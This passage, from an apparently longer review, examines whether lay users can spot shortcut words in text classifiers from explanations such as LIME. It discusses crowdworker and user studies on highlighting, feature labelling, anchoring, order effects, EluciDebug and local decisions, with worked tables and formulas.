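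The researchers tried nine ways of choosing the highlights on 100 reviews, with three workers for each question. Average scores ran from −0.07 to 0.07. Two methods highlighted words or phrases at random, and both scored 0.02. None of the other seven did significantly better than random highlighting, and LIME scored −0.02. A group that answered every question confidently would get the best score, 0.07, by being right 53.5% of the time. The workers hardly agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.054.

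The researchers had not planted any shortcuts, so this study did not test whether workers could find them. They expected the undertrained network to rely more on words that do not separate good reviews from bad, and hoped that people would notice. The workers also had only one review to judge from, whereas those in the 2016 experiment had six messages. But a deployed classifier may well have this kind of subtle weakness, and the explanations in this study gave lay users almost no warning of it.

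Another task in the study suggests why. The workers saw only the highlighted words, without the review, and guessed the label. They scored points for naming the label that the network had predicted, whether or not it was correct. The network was highly confident in all of these predictions. With LIME's words, the workers scored 0.74 when the network was right and 0.64 when it was wrong. The words behind a confident mistake pointed to the wrong label almost as clearly as the words behind a correct prediction pointed to the right one, so a person looking for words that seem out of place would often have found none.

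Another task used uncertain predictions. Workers saw the predicted label, its probability and the top words for and against it, and had to name the true label. When the network was wrong, the average score was between −0.40 and −0.55 for every method, including random highlights, so most people must have accepted the network's mistake.

A second data set, of scientific abstracts, gave somewhat better results for spotting the weaker network. That network had been trained on only one specialty in each field, such as quantum physics for all of physics. On abstracts that both networks classified correctly, the two best methods scored 0.24 and 0.22, while random highlights scored below zero. On abstracts that both got wrong, no method clearly won. These results cannot be applied to crowdworkers reading product reviews, because the participants were graduates and postgraduate students in computing,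 mathematics, physics and engineering who knew the vocabulary, and some must have known something about machine learning.

### When nobody mentions the shortcut

People find a shortcut more easily when they already suspect it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using images instead of text. About half of their 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model, so they were not a lay sample and should, if anything, have done better than lay users.

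The researchers planted three kinds of shortcut in image classifiers: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They checked whether a classifier relied on a shortcut by adding it to images that lacked it and measuring how often the prediction switched to the associated class. They counted the classifier as relying on the shortcut if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time.

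Participants then judged classifiers of dog breeds. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other in the dark. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had no explanation. Others had one of three kinds: SmoothGrad, which marks the influential parts of the picture; TCAV, which scores the influence of concepts that someone has named in advance; or a ranking of the training images that influenced the prediction most. These are the median ratings:

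| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group gave the model with the shortcut a median rating below the middle of the scale. The explanations lowered its rating from 4 to 3, which suggests some doubt, but participants who saw training images were just as doubtful about the normal model. Only the group given both the warning and TCAV rated the model with the shortcut negatively. Someone has to name the suspected concept before TCAV can test for it, so it is of little use against a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

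Ribeiro and colleagues had reported a much better result with images. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue before they saw any explanations, and 25 did so afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three. But the ten test pictures included a husky in snow that the classifier had called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it had called a husky. Nearly half of the students had already guessed from those two mistakes that snow mattered, and the explanations then confirmed it.

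Adebayo and colleagues also looked for false alarms, but in the explanations rather than in people's answers. They put the tag on images and explained the predictions of normal models, which ignore it. The methods that mark parts of a picture often marked the tag anyway. For the dog breeds, their maps scored between 0.73 and 0.81 for similarity to a map that marked only the tag, where a score over 0.75 counts as high. A user who rejected the tag on that evidence would be correcting a fault that the model did not have. Such a mistake may be harmless in a text classifier, since deleting a word that the classifier ignores changes nothing. But a researcher who counted the deletion as a hit would overstate how much the user had repaired. Adebayo and colleagues note that in a similar test on text classifiers, the success of a scoring method depended on the task and the kind of shortcut.

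### Newer classifiers

None of these experiments measured how many shortcuts lay users catch in a text classifier built on a transformer, the kind of neural network behind BERT and today's large language models. Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, but without lay users. Researchers could measure hit and false-alarm rates by planting shortcuts and recording which words people reject. Planting flaws is not difficult. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) did it to three words in a naive Bayes classifier.

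Recent work with people shows more about how they reason than about how many shortcuts they find. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), participants saw words that a classifier used to recognise fake reviews. When they saw the words without an explanation of why they mattered, they either ignored them or made up reasons, which were often wrong. The researchers then had a large language model suggest language patterns that could explain the words. Eight participants began to reason about those patterns instead of single words, and people became more selective about when to rely on the classifier.

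A person who can invent a reason for a shortcut has no motive to delete it. Someone who sees "premium" among the signs of a good review will think of quality, not of seat covers. Accurate suggested patterns could prevent that mistake, but a language model can also produce a plausible explanation for a word that predicts the label only by accident. A fair test would include some shortcuts and check whether the suggestions make people more likely to keep them. The study's findings cover how people interpreted the words and how much they relied on the classifier, not whether they would keep shortcuts.

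### Pooling several workers' votes

If one worker's choices are unreliable, researchers can ask several workers and follow the majority. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey recommends relying on collective feedback over individual feedback, and the FIND study (2020) pooled several crowdworkers' judgements of each feature that its network had learned. Ribeiro and colleagues instead gave each worker a separate classifier, but they also counted how often the workers chose the same words. When submodular pick chose the messages, workers selected about 200 words for deletion. At least half of the workers selected 174 of these words, and all of them selected 68. A majority rule would therefore have kept most of the deletions, while a unanimity rule would have kept only about a third.

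Suppose each of five workers deletes a particular word with probability p, and they decide independently. The chance that at least three of them delete it is

P(majority deletes) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five votes, and the 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which workers cast them. The table applies the formula to four words from the car accessories shop, using invented probabilities for a single worker.

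| Word | Right decision | One worker deletes it | At least one of five | At least three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kevin | delete | 70% | 99.8% | 84% | 17% |
| premium | delete | 20% | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |
| fit | keep | 70% | 99.8% | 84% | 17% |
| great | keep | 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |

Majority voting improves the decisions on "kevin" and "great", which most workers get right. It makes the decisions on "premium" and "fit" worse, because it turns a common mistake into a nearly certain one. A single worker has a 20% chance of catching "premium", but the panel has only a 6% chance. Changing the number of votes needed does not solve this. If one vote is enough, the panel catches "premium" two times in three, but it also deletes "fit" almost every time and "great" 41% of the time. If all five must agree, the panel keeps most of the sound words but misses most of the shortcuts.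 No threshold can delete "kevin" and reliably keep "fit", because workers delete both equally often.

Pooling workers' answers also improves accuracy only slightly when each worker is close to guessing. If three workers each have a 53.5% chance of picking the better of two networks, their majority is right 55% of the time.

Some studies treat the workers' vote as the correct answer. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), 137 crowdworkers looked at visual features that an image classifier used to recognise objects and said whether each was part of the object, part of the background or something separate. They judged 3,840 pairs of feature and object, and the number of tasks implies five judgements per pair. The researchers treated a feature as spurious if most of the workers placed it outside the object, which happened for 468 pairs. The workers' accuracy can't be calculated from this, because the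 majority is correct by definition. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) had three annotators check each shortcut that a program had found in BERT classifiers, using sample sentences that contained the word. It acknowledges that it had no true labels to compare their judgements with, and that whether a word is a shortcut can be subjective and depend on the context.

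The binomial calculation also assumes that workers decide independently, but besides sharing a language, they read the same instructions and usually see the same texts. Suppose that in half of the reviews containing "kevin" the name is clearly a signature and 90% of workers delete it, while in the other half it appears mid-sentence and only 50% do. One worker with a random review still deletes it 70% of the time. But if all five see the same review, the majority deletes the name 99% of the time in the clear case and 50% in the unclear one, so the average is 75% instead of 84%. Giving each worker a different review containing the word would bring the figure back to 84%. If the reviews containing "fit" vary as much, this would also strengthen the majority for that word, which would mean more false alarms.

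## Which words people choose, and how the explanation sways them

Ribeiro and colleagues' crowdworkers could only delete words, but an earlier study by Stumpf and colleagues, *Toward Harnessing User Feedback for Machine Learning* (2007), let people suggest any correction they liked. The researchers showed participants paper mock-ups of an email classifier with explanations of its predictions, and asked them to think aloud about how to improve it. Participants easily came up with suggestions. This table lists the kinds of suggestions they made, with invented examples for Roger's email.

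| Kind of suggestion | Example |
|---|---|
| Change a word's weight | "*Inning* should count for more" |
| Use different words | "Look at *bullpen* and forget *roger*" |
| Combine words | "*Save* means baseball if *bullpen* is in the same email" |
| Use a relationship | "This is a reply to something in my baseball folder" |
| Change how the program works | "If it could be either sport, ask me" |

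A naive Bayes classifier can use the first two kinds directly, but it can use a combination only if someone adds the pair to its word list. The last two kinds need a different program. Ghai, Liao and colleagues later ran a similar exercise with other data, and reported in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) that most of the suggestions were about which words to use. In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (2009), a follow-up to their earlier study, Stumpf and colleagues treated the words a person chose as a second classifier, whose guesses helped train the first.

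People based their suggestions mostly on common sense and their knowledge of English. They could tell that "bullpen" is a baseball word but not how many baseball emails contain it, and a classifier gains little from a word that rarely occurs.

### The oracle's list

To find out how much this matters, researchers compare people's words with those of an oracle, a program that knows the correct label of every text and picks the statistically best words. The usual yardstick is information gain, which measures how much the uncertainty about the label falls once you know whether a text contains the word:

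information gain = H(label) − [P(present) × H(label | present) + P(absent) × H(label | absent)]

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when two labels are equally likely and 0 when the label is certain. In an invented example, there are 50 hockey emails and 50 baseball emails, and the hockey fans quote each other more often ("Bob writes: ...") because they argue more.

| Word | Hockey emails containing it | Baseball emails containing it | Information gain |
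|---|---|---|---|
| inning | 0 | 20 | 0.24 |
| writes | 40 | 15 | 0.19 |
| bullpen | 0 | 2 | 0.02 |

An oracle would rank "writes" far above "bullpen", but nearly everyone who knows baseball would do the opposite. "Bullpen" is never misleading in these emails, but it is enough to classify only two of the hundred.

Raghavan, Madani and Jones made this comparison in the mid-2000s in *InterActive Feature Selection*. For each of five sorting tasks, including baseball against hockey and cars against motorcycles, they mixed the oracle's twenty best words with words from much further down its ranking. People saw one word at a time, without context, and marked it as relevant or not. On average, they found 65% of the oracle's twenty words, and 58% of the words they marked were among those twenty. A classifier trained on 50 labelled documents did much worse. It found 38% of the twenty, and 35% of the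 words it picked were among them.

Marking a word took 2.8 seconds, while labelling a whole document took 14.3 seconds. However, only eight people took part, and five of them were computer science students, so the study is weak evidence about lay users. Most participants felt they knew little about the topics, and those who knew least found the words very hard to judge. Participants also said some context would have helped.

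People missed a third of the oracle's words, but early in training their words helped a classifier as much as the oracle's did. Raghavan and colleagues fed people's recorded answers to a program that requested feedback on words while it learned, and that multiplied the values of the approved words by ten. With only seven labelled documents, the program's F1 averaged 0.33 over the five tasks without any help with words, and 0.56 with either the oracle's words or people's. After 22 documents, it averaged 0.72 with the oracle's words and 0.67 with people's. Most of the early improvement probably comes from a few highly informative words, which people recognise. In the task with cars and motorcycles, the two most informative words were "car" and "bike".

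### Forty-three people and "writes"

In that study, people only had to recognise good words. Finding them in a text is harder. Wong, Oberst and colleagues (2011) tested this in *End-User Feature Labeling* with 43 participants who were closer to lay users. Most were students, and none studied computer science or had a background in machine learning. Each had twelve minutes to read 24 newsgroup messages, already sorted into computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space, and highlight whatever they thought would help a program sort future messages. They could choose single words, phrases, punctuation, or words from different parts of a message.

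The researchers scored each choice on its information gain and its relatedness to the topic. The relatedness scores, which run from −1 to 1, came from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense statements that volunteers entered.

| What people highlighted | Example | Number per person | Information gain | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word the program already used | sale | 19.4 | 0.040 | 0.280 |
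| Phrase | space shuttle | 6.0 | 0.048 | 0.394 |
| Separate words together | cold, flu | 4.1 | 0.011 | 0.359 |
| Something with punctuation | for sale, $ | 2.7 | 0.056 | 0.243 |
| Common word the program had dropped | asking | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.412 |
| All choices | | 32.3 | 0.035 | 0.308 |
| The oracle's choices | | | 0.078 | 0.231 |

People's choices had less than half the information gain of the oracle's but were more closely related to the topics. Relatedness accounted for only 4% of the variation in information gain. For example, "cold" with "flu" obviously suggests medicine, but few messages contain both words. Wong and colleagues call the relationship helpful, which is true on average but overstates its strength.

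The oracle's first choice for medicine was "writes", which none of the 43 people picked. The word probably comes from the line above a quoted message, as in the hockey example. If so, it is a shortcut that shows people in the medical group replied to one another, and it would not help in recognising a medical web page. By the oracle's standard, all 43 people missed the best word for the topic, but they might have been right to pass over it if the test set were shifted.

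The gap of 0.035 to 0.078 therefore combines two effects that the scores can't separate. People overlooked useful words, and they ignored words that only work in this collection. The oracle also had an advantage that no real adviser could have, because it calculated information gain from the whole collection, including the messages the researchers later used to test the classifiers.

*End-User Feature Labeling* (Das, Moore and colleagues, 2013), an extended version of the same research, tested more learning methods on the choices of the same 43 people. Performance was measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four topics. Classifiers scored up to about ten points lower with people's words than with the oracle's. The three methods that learned only from the labelled messages still did significantly better with people's words than with none, as long as the program accepted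 the phrases and combinations people had made up. When it ignored them, one of the three no longer showed a significant gain.

### People who offer no words at all

Those participants were told to give at least two suggestions per topic. *Behavioral Factors in Interactive Training of Text Classifiers*, a 2012 study by Settles and Zhu, shows what crowdworkers do when suggesting words is optional. Their program, DUALIST, let people label documents, accept or ignore words that the program proposed, and type in words of their own. An earlier test had gone very well, but all five participants were computer science researchers. Settles and Zhu repeated the test on Mechanical Turk and analysed the work of 171 people, 55 of whom had the full program.

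| Words typed in | Science messages (6 minutes) | Film reviews (10 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 people | 11 people |
| Some | 9 people (2–19 words) | 13 people (1–15 words) |
| Many | 5 people (24–42 words) | 8 people (21–62 words) |

Twenty of the 55 people (36%) never typed in a word. In both tasks, those who did had more accurate classifiers. For film reviews, each extra word was associated with about 0.2 percentage points more accuracy, or four points for twenty words, after controlling for people's other actions. For the science messages, the same calculation showed no gain per word. Balancing the words across topics seemed to matter more there, though the evidence was weak.

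Nobody assigned people to the groups, so the extra words may not have caused the better results. Someone who types forty words about films is probably also keener or knows more about films. Still, a system that expects every user to contribute words would get none from about a third of these people.

### Simulated users

Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI, their procedure for correcting labels and explanations together, with simulated users, who always give feedback. Ghai and colleagues point out that Teso and Kersting claimed three benefits for such explanations without testing those claims on people: more trust, better feedback because the explanation directs the user's attention, and a way for the user to say that the program was right for the wrong reason.

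A simulation can show whether an update technique works when the corrections are perfect. If the classifier doesn't improve even then, there is little point in recruiting people. But a simulation that selects words by their known importance will overstate what people supply, because people can mistake a related word for an informative one and may stop after three suggestions. It also uses only words in the classifier's vocabulary, while about 40% of the choices in Wong and colleagues' study were phrases, combinations and other items outside it.

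Das and colleagues found that perfect feedback improves the results of some techniques more than others, which makes its effect harder to correct for. Some of their methods also learned from unlabeled messages, partly by using the chosen words to guess the labels. One of these methods raised the macro-F1 on the newsgroup messages from 0.635 to 0.809 with ten oracle words per topic, but with the 43 participants' words it did worse than if it had ignored them. Another method, generalized expectation, reached 0.823 with the oracle's words but came last with the participants' words, because in that set-up it depended on the words alone. A developer who chose a method based on the simulation could have picked one that real users would make worse.

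The replay that Raghavan and colleagues used is a better compromise, since it gives the program answers that people actually gave. It works only while the questions stay the same, because once the classifier changes and shows a new explanation, nobody knows how those people would have responded to it.

### The pull of a displayed answer

In the studies by Raghavan, Wong and Das, people chose words without seeing an explanation. In a debugging session, however, users see the classifier's answer and its reasons before they have formed an opinion. For text, Smith-Renner and colleagues compared the words their participants named with the model's own. Ghai and colleagues examined the explanation's influence on users more directly, but they used tabular data rather than text.

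Participants read profiles from a US census data set, listing details such as age, occupation, education and marital status, and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. The program, a logistic regression, learned from their answers during the task. It always selected the profile whose prediction was least certain, a procedure called active learning. The 36 crowdworkers in the analysis formed three groups of twelve. The first group saw only the profile, the second also saw the program's prediction, and the third saw both plus a bar chart of the five details that had most influenced the prediction. About five in six participants said they had little or no knowledge of AI.

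The researchers first gave participants income statistics and 20 practice profiles. Each participant then judged 20 profiles for a beginner model, which had started with two examples, and 20 for a mature model, which had already received 200 correct answers.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model (beginner) | Agreed with the model (mature) | Were correct (beginner) | Were correct (mature) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
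| Profile only | 55.0% | 47.9% | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| Profile and prediction | 58.3% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 58.8% |
| Profile, prediction and explanation | 62.9% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 55.0% |

The first group did not see the model's answer, so they could agree with it only by coincidence. The third group agreed with it about ten percentage points more often. Ghai and colleagues call this anchoring, the influence of a displayed answer on a person's own judgement. But the second and third groups did not differ significantly, so most of the influence may have come from the prediction rather than the explanation. With only twelve people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the explanation.

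People in the third group were about as accurate as the others, and their models learned about as much. This may be because of the profiles the program chose. If a share s of a person's answers switches to the model's answer, and the model is right on a proportion a of those, then in a task with two possible answers

change in accuracy = s × a − s × (1 − a) = s(2a − 1)

When the model is right half the time, the gains and losses cancel out, whatever s is. A program that asks about its least certain cases is probably near that point. Switching 10% of answers would raise the person's accuracy by eight points if the model were right on 90% of them, and lower it by eight points if the model were wrong on 90%. The drop is the greater concern when people are looking for shortcuts, because the classifier is often confident and wrong on the texts that could reveal one.

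People may also go along with the program because it takes less effort. Those who saw only the profile rated the beginner task 4.1 on a five-point scale of mental effort, compared with 2.9 for those who saw the prediction and explanation. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), which presents a later version of this research, nevertheless lists mental workload among the drawbacks of such explanations, alongside anchoring. As remedies, Ghai and colleagues suggest asking for the person's own answer before showing the explanation, or showing a few important details without the prediction, though they had not tried either.

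### Comments on whatever looks odd

The explanation had a clearer effect on what people wrote. Those who saw only the prediction explained their judgement by naming the details they thought should decide it, such as occupation and years of education. Of the twelve who saw the bar chart, nine commented on the chart itself, often on something that surprised them. One asked "how is divorce a positive thing", and another was unsure why being female should count against a high income.

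Surprise helps someone looking for shortcuts notice "kevin", but a user who spends her time on "kevin" and "fit" may not ask about "premium". Some people mentioned things missing from the chart, such as age, so the display didn't completely determine what they thought about.

Most of the comments on the chart were about weights, whereas Stumpf and colleagues' participants had mostly wanted to change the words. A comment that marital status "should be weighted somewhat less", for example, gives a direction but no amount. The developer has to decide whether "somewhat" means 5% or 50%, as Smith-Renner and colleagues did when they chose 20%. Asking users for a number would not necessarily help, since they have no way of knowing the right one.

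Two people were confused by the arithmetic. Most people in the census earn less than $80,000, so the model's starting score favoured the lower income, like the log prior odds in Roger's email. The chart showed this starting score as a separate bar. One person complained that "literally all of the information" pointed to a high income, although the model predicted a low one. A user who misreads the display like this may try to correct a word that needs no correction.

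People's ratings of the explanations were more reliable than these confusions suggest. They rated explanations of correct predictions higher than those of incorrect ones. They also seemed to rate explanations higher when they wrongly rejected a prediction than when they rightly rejected one, though the evidence for this was too weak to rely on. A program could treat a rejection as tentative, and give it less weight, when the person rated the explanation highly.

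The explanation also changed people's opinion of the model. People who saw explanations rated their trust in the beginner model at 2.4 on a five-point scale and in the mature model at 3.0, while people who saw only the profiles trusted both about equally. The difference was reasonable, since the mature model was much better. But people who saw explanations were less satisfied with the task, at about 3.2 compared with 4.1 for those who didn't. Ghai and colleagues suspect that watching a weak model's reasoning frustrated them.

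These reactions also vary from person to person. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* names three traits that affect how people receive an explanation: knowledge of the task, experience with AI, and need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking). Knowledge of the task matters because people who already have an answer can compare it with the model's instead of relying on the model's alone.

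### Moving boxes onto faces

People may also be influenced by the order in which they see good and bad explanations. Someone who sees ten bad explanations first may distrust the good ones that follow. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when early information counts for too much, and a recency effect when late information does. Nourani and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who first saw a system's mistakes distrusted it, while those who first saw its successes relied on it too much. But their participants chose which cases to look at and could not correct anything.

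Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (2026), ran two larger experiments in which people did make corrections. The 713 participants, recruited on Prolific, looked at heavily blurred photographs that each contained one face. The researchers had placed a box on each photograph and presented it as the part that had led a classifier to detect a face, though there was no classifier. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place.

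In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 pictures, and 60% of the boxes were correct. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another, it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. The researchers scored each answer by how much of the true face area the final box covered. The groups averaged 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75, so the order made almost no difference.

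The researchers describe the quality of the feedback as generally satisfactory, but people scored only 0.11 higher than they would have by confirming every box. Of the 40 boxes, 24 were correct, 8 covered a quarter of the face and 8 missed it completely, so confirming them all would have scored (24 + 8 × 0.25)/40, or 0.65.

| The displayed box was | Score if people had confirmed every box | Actual score |
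|---|---|---|
| correct | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| partly or completely wrong | 0.125 | 0.69 |

People fixed most of the error when the box was wrong, but they also made correct boxes somewhat worse. Making a correct box worse resembles deleting "fit", although here it was mostly caused by the blur. The average score was 0.88 on easy pictures and 0.62 on difficult ones.

The wrong boxes also show how strongly the display influenced people. Pesenti and colleagues measured how much the final box overlapped with the one first displayed. Someone who always found the face exactly would have an overlap of 0.125 with the wrong boxes, because half of them covered a quarter of the face. The measured overlap was 0.14 for easy pictures and 0.22 for difficult ones. People almost ignored the misplaced box when they could make out the face and seem to have stayed closer to it when they couldn't, although careless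 placing could also explain some of the extra overlap.

Only the difficult pictures with wrong boxes showed what looks like an order effect. The overlap was 0.19 for people who had seen most of the errors early and 0.24 for the other two groups, which suggests that early errors made people slightly less willing to rely on the model. All three groups rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness nearly identically.

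The second experiment, with 354 people, had two sessions of 40 pictures and a pretend model update between them. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone, and in it the groups agreed with the model equally often and rated it equally well. The people who had seen the model improve were very slightly worse at fixing wrong boxes, scoring 0.68 against 0.69 and 0.70 in the other groups. Pesenti and colleagues warn that this difference may be noise, as may a similarly small one for a different group in the first experiment. They suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has been updated.

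### A face is easier to check than a word

These results are encouraging for face boxes, but they probably overstate how well people would correct a text classifier. A person can correctly judge a box by comparing it with the face she sees in the picture, without knowing anything about the training data. To correct a text classifier, she would have to judge whether a word like "fit" is a reliable sign of a complaint, and nothing in a review shows that.

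A box can also be partly right, since dragging it most of the way to the face improves the explanation. But deleting a word is either right or wrong, and a person who half understands why "minutes" is positive may still delete it.

The difficult pictures suggest that a display sways people more when they can't tell what the right answer is. If so, it should sway them more on words that are hard to judge, such as "fit" and "premium", than on words that are easy to judge. Nobody has tested this by planting both kinds of word in the same text classifier and changing the order in which people see them. Until someone does, the small order effects in these experiments are only weak evidence about text.

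The face task also left out plausible shortcuts. Every mistake was a visibly misplaced box. A real classifier might learn to detect faces by their glasses because most people in its training pictures wore them. Its box would still be on the face, so people doing this task would confirm it.

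## Whether the corrections make the classifier more accurate

The most favourable evidence comes from EluciDebug, the email program in which users can add words, remove them and change their weights. Kulesza and colleagues gave the full program to 40 people and a version without explanations or word controls to 37 others. After half an hour, the first group had more accurate classifiers, but the second group's are more accurate if the classifiers can use every word. In a later experiment with people who knew machine learning, deleting words did not improve accuracy.

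### Thirty minutes with EluciDebug

EluciDebug looks like an ordinary email program, with a list of folders, a list of messages and the text of the selected message. It shows its confidence in each prediction beside the message. One panel explains the selected prediction with a word cloud, a bar chart of how many messages each folder holds, and the confidence that results from combining the two. Another shows which messages contain a word as the user types it, so she can see, for example, that few messages contain "bullpen" before she adds it. A third lists every word the classifier uses, with bars she can drag up or down.

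The design follows two main principles: the program should explain its predictions, and users should be able to explain their corrections back to it. Kulesza and colleagues divide these principles into seven rules.

| Rule | How EluciDebug applies it |
|---|---|
| Be sound | The explanation uses the numbers that produced the prediction |
| Be complete | It covers folder sizes and confidence as well as words |
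| Don't overwhelm | The classifier starts with ten words |
| Be actionable | Users make corrections in the list of words itself |
| Be reversible | An undo button goes back as far as the user likes |
| Always honour feedback | Each correction changes the classifier |
| Show small changes | Arrows mark rises and falls, and a grey background marks messages that have just switched folders |

The task was to sort newsgroup messages into hockey and baseball. The classifier started with five labelled messages on each sport, and another 1,185 messages were unlabelled. The control group could improve the classifier only by labelling more messages.

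| Average per person | Full program | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Message views | 151 | 296 |
| F1 with the selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Helpfulness rating (out of 6) | 4.8 | 4.3 |

With the selected words, each action by people with the full program raised F1 by 0.34%, about twice the 0.16% for the control group. The people with the full program did not report a heavier workload.

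To measure understanding, the researchers asked participants how a classifier trained on three short messages about swimming and tennis would sort twelve new ones, and graded only their reasons. About three quarters of the difference between the groups' scores came from words with no obvious link to either sport, on which the full-program group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the other group 2.8. However, the full-program group had a list of the classifier's words in front of them during the test, which may partly explain their higher score. Neither group understood that the number of messages in each folder affects the prediction. The full-program group scored 1.8 out of 8 on this, although a chart in the program had displayed it for half an hour.

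People who understood their classifier better tended to have a more accurate one, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The experiment compared using all seven rules with using none, so it cannot show which rules mattered.

### Ten words or all of them

The two F1 rows in the table measure different things. In the first row, the control group's classifier used only the ten words with the highest information gain, which the program chose again after every label. People with the full program also started with ten words but had about 36 after adding and removing some. Kulesza and colleagues had already found that going from 10 to 50 automatically chosen words made no difference to F1, so the extra words alone may not explain the gap between the groups.

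For the second row, the researchers later retrained the classifiers on every word in the messages that people had labelled, ignoring the word corrections. The control group's classifiers did better because that group had labelled almost four times as many messages (182 versus 47).

The first column is less favorable to the corrections. The same people's 47 labels gave an F1 of 0.87 without their word corrections and 0.85 with them. The difference is small, and the paper does not test it. But it suggests that a developer who let the classifier use every word would have done about as well as the users who spent half an hour choosing words.

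Both groups had thirty minutes, so someone with plenty of messages to sort would do better to label them than to correct words. Corrections are more useful when there are few messages, as with Alice, who doesn't have enough email from Bob to train a classifier. After equal numbers of actions, the control group was never ahead. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that mixing labels and word corrections may be best where labelling is quick, but the word controls seem to have distracted people from labelling. Three people with the full program labelled nothing, while the least active person in the control group labelled 56 messages.

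The paper also describes no separate set of test messages, so people may have adjusted their words to fit the same messages used to measure their success. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) make this criticism of EluciDebug and one similar program in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*. They kept a separate test set for their own experiments, which participants never saw.

### One hundred crowdworkers and a made-up score

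A local decision is one made from the information at hand, without considering everything relevant. Wu and colleagues suspected that programs such as EluciDebug encourage local decisions, because users see one word or one mistake at a time and get an immediate response to each change. Many such decisions can together make the classifier worse, even when each is sensible by itself.

The researchers first wanted to know what people base these decisions on. They asked 100 workers on Mechanical Turk to judge whether each of 56 words would help a program tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For each word, the workers saw ten short excerpts from reviews and two scores, which supposedly showed how well the program would do with and without the word. There was no program, and the researchers had invented the scores so that they were unrelated to how emotional the word was. For "amazing",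 the scores were 52 with the word and 94 without it, and for "life" they were 96 and 58.

People relied on the meaning of the word much more than on the score. The researchers fitted this formula to the answers:

log-odds of "relevant" = −1.30 + 1.06 × score gain + 3.46 × sentiment − 0.62 × score gain × sentiment

"Score gain" is how much better the program supposedly did with the word, and "sentiment" is the strength of the word's positive or negative meaning in a dictionary. Wu and colleagues rescaled both but do not give the scale. If each has a maximum of 1, as their comments on the formula imply, it gives these probabilities:

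| Word | Displayed scores | Chance that a worker calls it relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No difference | 21% |
| Neutral | Strongly favour using it | 44% |
| Strongly emotional | No difference | 90% |
| Strongly emotional | Strongly favour dropping it | 85% |

Workers would probably remove a word like "fit" more often than not, even if the program showed a large benefit from it, because the word is neutral in the dictionary, though useful in reviews of car parts. Workers took longer when the score contradicted a word's meaning, so they noticed the conflict, but they usually went with what they already believed.

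### Twenty-five practitioners and a real classifier

In their second experiment, Wu and colleagues used a real classifier but different participants. All 25 were students and researchers who had taken a machine-learning course or built models themselves, so none of them was a lay user.

Each participant worked on a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees that vote on the label. It learned from 400 film reviews and started with about 6,460 terms (words and short phrases). The participant judged the 56 terms with the highest information gain. For each term, the program trained one version of the classifier with it and one without, tested both on a development set (100 reviews kept aside for checking changes), and showed the two F1 scores. If the participant called the term irrelevant, the program removed it before moving on to the next. The final test used 2,500 other reviews.

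| Average F1 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Development set | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Test set | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The development scores suggested progress, but the classifiers did no better on new reviews. Wu and colleagues write in their discussion that practitioners degraded the models, but the fall of 0.011 they report was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The published figures are also hard to reconcile, because a mean fall of 0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.019 over 25 people would normally be significant. The safest conclusion is that the deletions did not improve the classifiers and may have made them worse.

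Participants had little opportunity to improve the classifier, because they could only delete words, and the words they chose from were those that best separated the two classes in the data. On average, they deleted 28 of the 56 words, including 14 of the about 26 that the displayed scores favoured deleting. Deleting 28 words at random would have included 13 of those on average.

The study did not measure whether lay users' corrections would have the same effect on a real classifier, and the crowdworkers in the first experiment had no real classifier to correct. The practitioners' answers followed almost the same formula as the crowdworkers', with weights of 1.10 for the score and 3.27 for sentiment, so there is little reason to expect lay users to do better at this task. This is still an inference, and the crowdworkers differed more from one another than the practitioners did.

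### How sensible deletions add up to a worse classifier

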